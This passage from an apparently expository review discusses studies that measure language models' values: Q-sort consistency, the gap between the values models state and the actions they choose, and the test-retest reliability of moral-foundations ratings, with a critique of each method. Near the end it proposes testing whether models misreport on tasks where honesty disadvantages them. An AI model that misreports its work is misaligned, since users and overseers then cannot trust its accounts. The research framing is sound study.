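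| Model | Agreement between repeated sorts | Procrustes similarity to people | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.372 | 0.105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.371 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | Undefined | Undefined |

These scores are low, but it isn't clear that the human and model maps measure the same thing. The human map comes from the three viewpoints, so it shows which statements people ranked high and low, while a model's map comes from the differences between its own ten sorts. The standard method first subtracts each statement's average position, and the study seems to have done this, since it treats three repeats as too few for a three-dimensional map. If so, a statement that a model put first every time would contribute nothing to its map. Qwen3-32B, which gave the same order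 every time, has no map.

A simpler check in the paper is more informative about priorities. It correlates each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembles. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so no model's ranking closely matched any of the three viewpoints. The low correlations may partly reflect the difficulty of ranking 140 statements in one long list, which people didn't have to do.

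The wording of the instructions also affected the rankings. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at the higher temperature. The model's inconsistency explains only part of this, because if single sorts correlate at 0.47, averages of three should correlate at about 0.73 when the wording makes no difference.

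Forced ranking is a better test of priority than counting labels because it compares every statement with every other. But it compares them in the abstract, and Zheng and colleagues say that future work still needs to link the rankings to consequential behaviour.

### Choosing between two written actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested whether models' choices of action fit their stated values. They paired 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria, and combined each pair with each of 56 values from Schwartz's work. For each of the resulting 7,392 cases, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, making 14,784 actions.

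Seven models rated their agreement with each value in response to eight versions of the question. In a separate task, which also had eight versions, they chose between the two actions. The researchers reduced each set of answers to "agree" or "disagree" and counted the mismatches. The F1 scores below are averages over the 12 countries.

| Model | Endorses the value, chooses against it | Rejects the value, chooses for it | Mismatches | F1 |
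|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.2% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% | 0.18 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the F1 scores and describe the gaps between the models' stated values and choices as substantial, but the two matched in 81 to 86 percent of cases. Both results can hold because F1 here measures only how well the "disagree" answers match, and the models agreed with most values. The raw percentages overstate consistency for the same reason, since a model that agreed with every value and always chose the matching action would score 100 percent. Judging from the published figures, agreement corrected for chance is a kappa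 of roughly 0.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The direction of the mismatches also differed between models. GPT-3.5-turbo seems to have chosen the action that expresses the value about 97 percent of the time, regardless of its stated position on the value. It may just have been selecting the more active or positive description. Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and then chose against it.

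Some mismatches between the values a model endorses and the actions it chooses may come from how the actions were written. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group publicly when it disagreed with them, instead of supporting them in every instance. Many loyal people would make the same choice. In another, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, all ordinary parts of a manager's job.

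People from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the actions and judged 88 percent correct. If about one action in eight is faulty, these faults could account for a noticeable part of the mismatch rate of 14 to 19 percent. One of the researchers also read 7,106 mismatches for signs of possible harm and found them in 480, or about 7 percent.

These choices are closer to behaviour than survey answers are, but the models were still answering multiple-choice questions, and none of them managed a team or criticised anyone. The study is good evidence that a model's stated view of a value isn't enough to predict which description it will choose, and weaker evidence about what it would do with a real task.

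### The same scenarios five times

If a model's value profile changes every time it is measured, it can't describe a lasting priority. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues tested for such changes in GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3. They gave each chatbot the same 90 short scenarios five times within five hours, in a different order each time. Each scenario violated one of six moral foundations, the usual five plus liberty. The chatbot rated how wrong the act was, from 0 to 4, and explained its rating in one sentence.

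The researchers used an intraclass correlation, which is high when ratings differ between scenarios but stay the same between repeats. It ranged from 0.51 for Gemini to 0.77 for GPT-4. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 to 0.94, but that measures the reliability of the average of five ratings. A user who asks once gets one rating, so the intraclass correlations are the relevant figures.

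Some foundations were much less stable than others. The correlation was 0.90 for Grok's ratings of sanctity scenarios but only 0.05 for Gemini's ratings of loyalty scenarios. The second figure may exaggerate the inconsistency, because the correlation is also low when a model gives all the scenarios similar ratings.

Oliver and colleagues present this in the abstract as a test of the models' explanations, but they report reliability only for the ratings. A chatbot could rate the same act 2 every time while appealing to loyalty in one explanation and care in the next. They sorted the 2,700 explanations by foundation, but compared the labels with the foundation each scenario was supposed to violate, not with the labels from other repeats. It is therefore still unknown whether the explanations keep the same moral profile, though anyone could investigate this with the published responses.

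The labels would need improving first. The paper reports 88 percent accuracy, but that figure includes 1,903 explanations for which the procedure kept the first label because it matched the intended foundation. For the other 797, the final classifier was right only about 60 percent of the time.

Even if the ratings were stable, the test might not measure values. A model that rated scenarios by the number of alarming words in them would give the same ratings every time. All six chatbots rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity, but the care and fairness scenarios may describe worse acts. People's ratings of the same scenarios would help show whether they do.

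The Q-methodology results have the same problem. Qwen3-32B's perfect consistency could reflect firm priorities or a habit such as listing the statements in the order it received them. To tell which, researchers would have to shuffle the statements, change the wording, and check whether the ranking predicts anything else the model does.

### Does moral language reveal people's moral concerns?

With people, researchers can at least compare what someone writes with how that person answers a questionnaire. Kennedy and colleagues (2021) did this with Facebook posts and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. People's language carried traces of their moral concerns, and the link was strongest for the purity foundation and weakest for fairness.

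We can't assume that this pattern holds for models. A person who often writes about purity may well have a religious life outside Facebook that explains both the posts and the questionnaire answers, whereas a model may write about purity because a user asked for a sermon. If the pattern did hold, a high count for purity would be better evidence of a concern for purity than a high count for fairness would be of a concern for fairness.

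Researchers also have no settled questionnaire result to compare a model's language with. Oliver and colleagues cite one 2024 study in which models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire didn't correlate with their ratings of scenarios, and another study in which neither measure predicted how models chose between moral statements. Some difference is unsurprising, because the questionnaire covers general principles and the scenarios describe particular acts. Still, if two tests of the same foundations disagree, a label count that matches one may well contradict the other.

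### Are expressed values worth measuring?

There is a good case for measuring the values expressed in a model's text even if they reveal nothing about the values the model holds. People who ask a chatbot about lending money may act on its reply. If thousands of them get advice that stresses security and hardly mentions family, that advice affects them whether or not the model has any lasting concern for security. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that people already use language models as moral advisers, including under time pressure. Labels on ordinary replies are better evidence for studying this influence than a survey of the model, because few users ask a chatbot to rate 56 values.

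Counts of value labels are an equally unreliable way to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. Snoswell and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that how well a model understands moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on that understanding. Researchers also rarely test conduct. Of the 69 evaluations Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases and only two put models in interactive situations where one decision leads to the next. A company that wants a model to handle refunds honestly should therefore test it on refunds, even if the model often praises honesty in conversation.

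The two kinds of evidence could still be related. Researchers could count the values in several models' advice, then give the same models tasks in which honesty puts them at a disadvantage, and see whether the models that appeal to honesty more often also misreport less. They would need many more models than the twelve in the study by Zheng and colleagues, because with twelve, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.8. Twelve models from only four families would provide even less information, because related models aren't independent.
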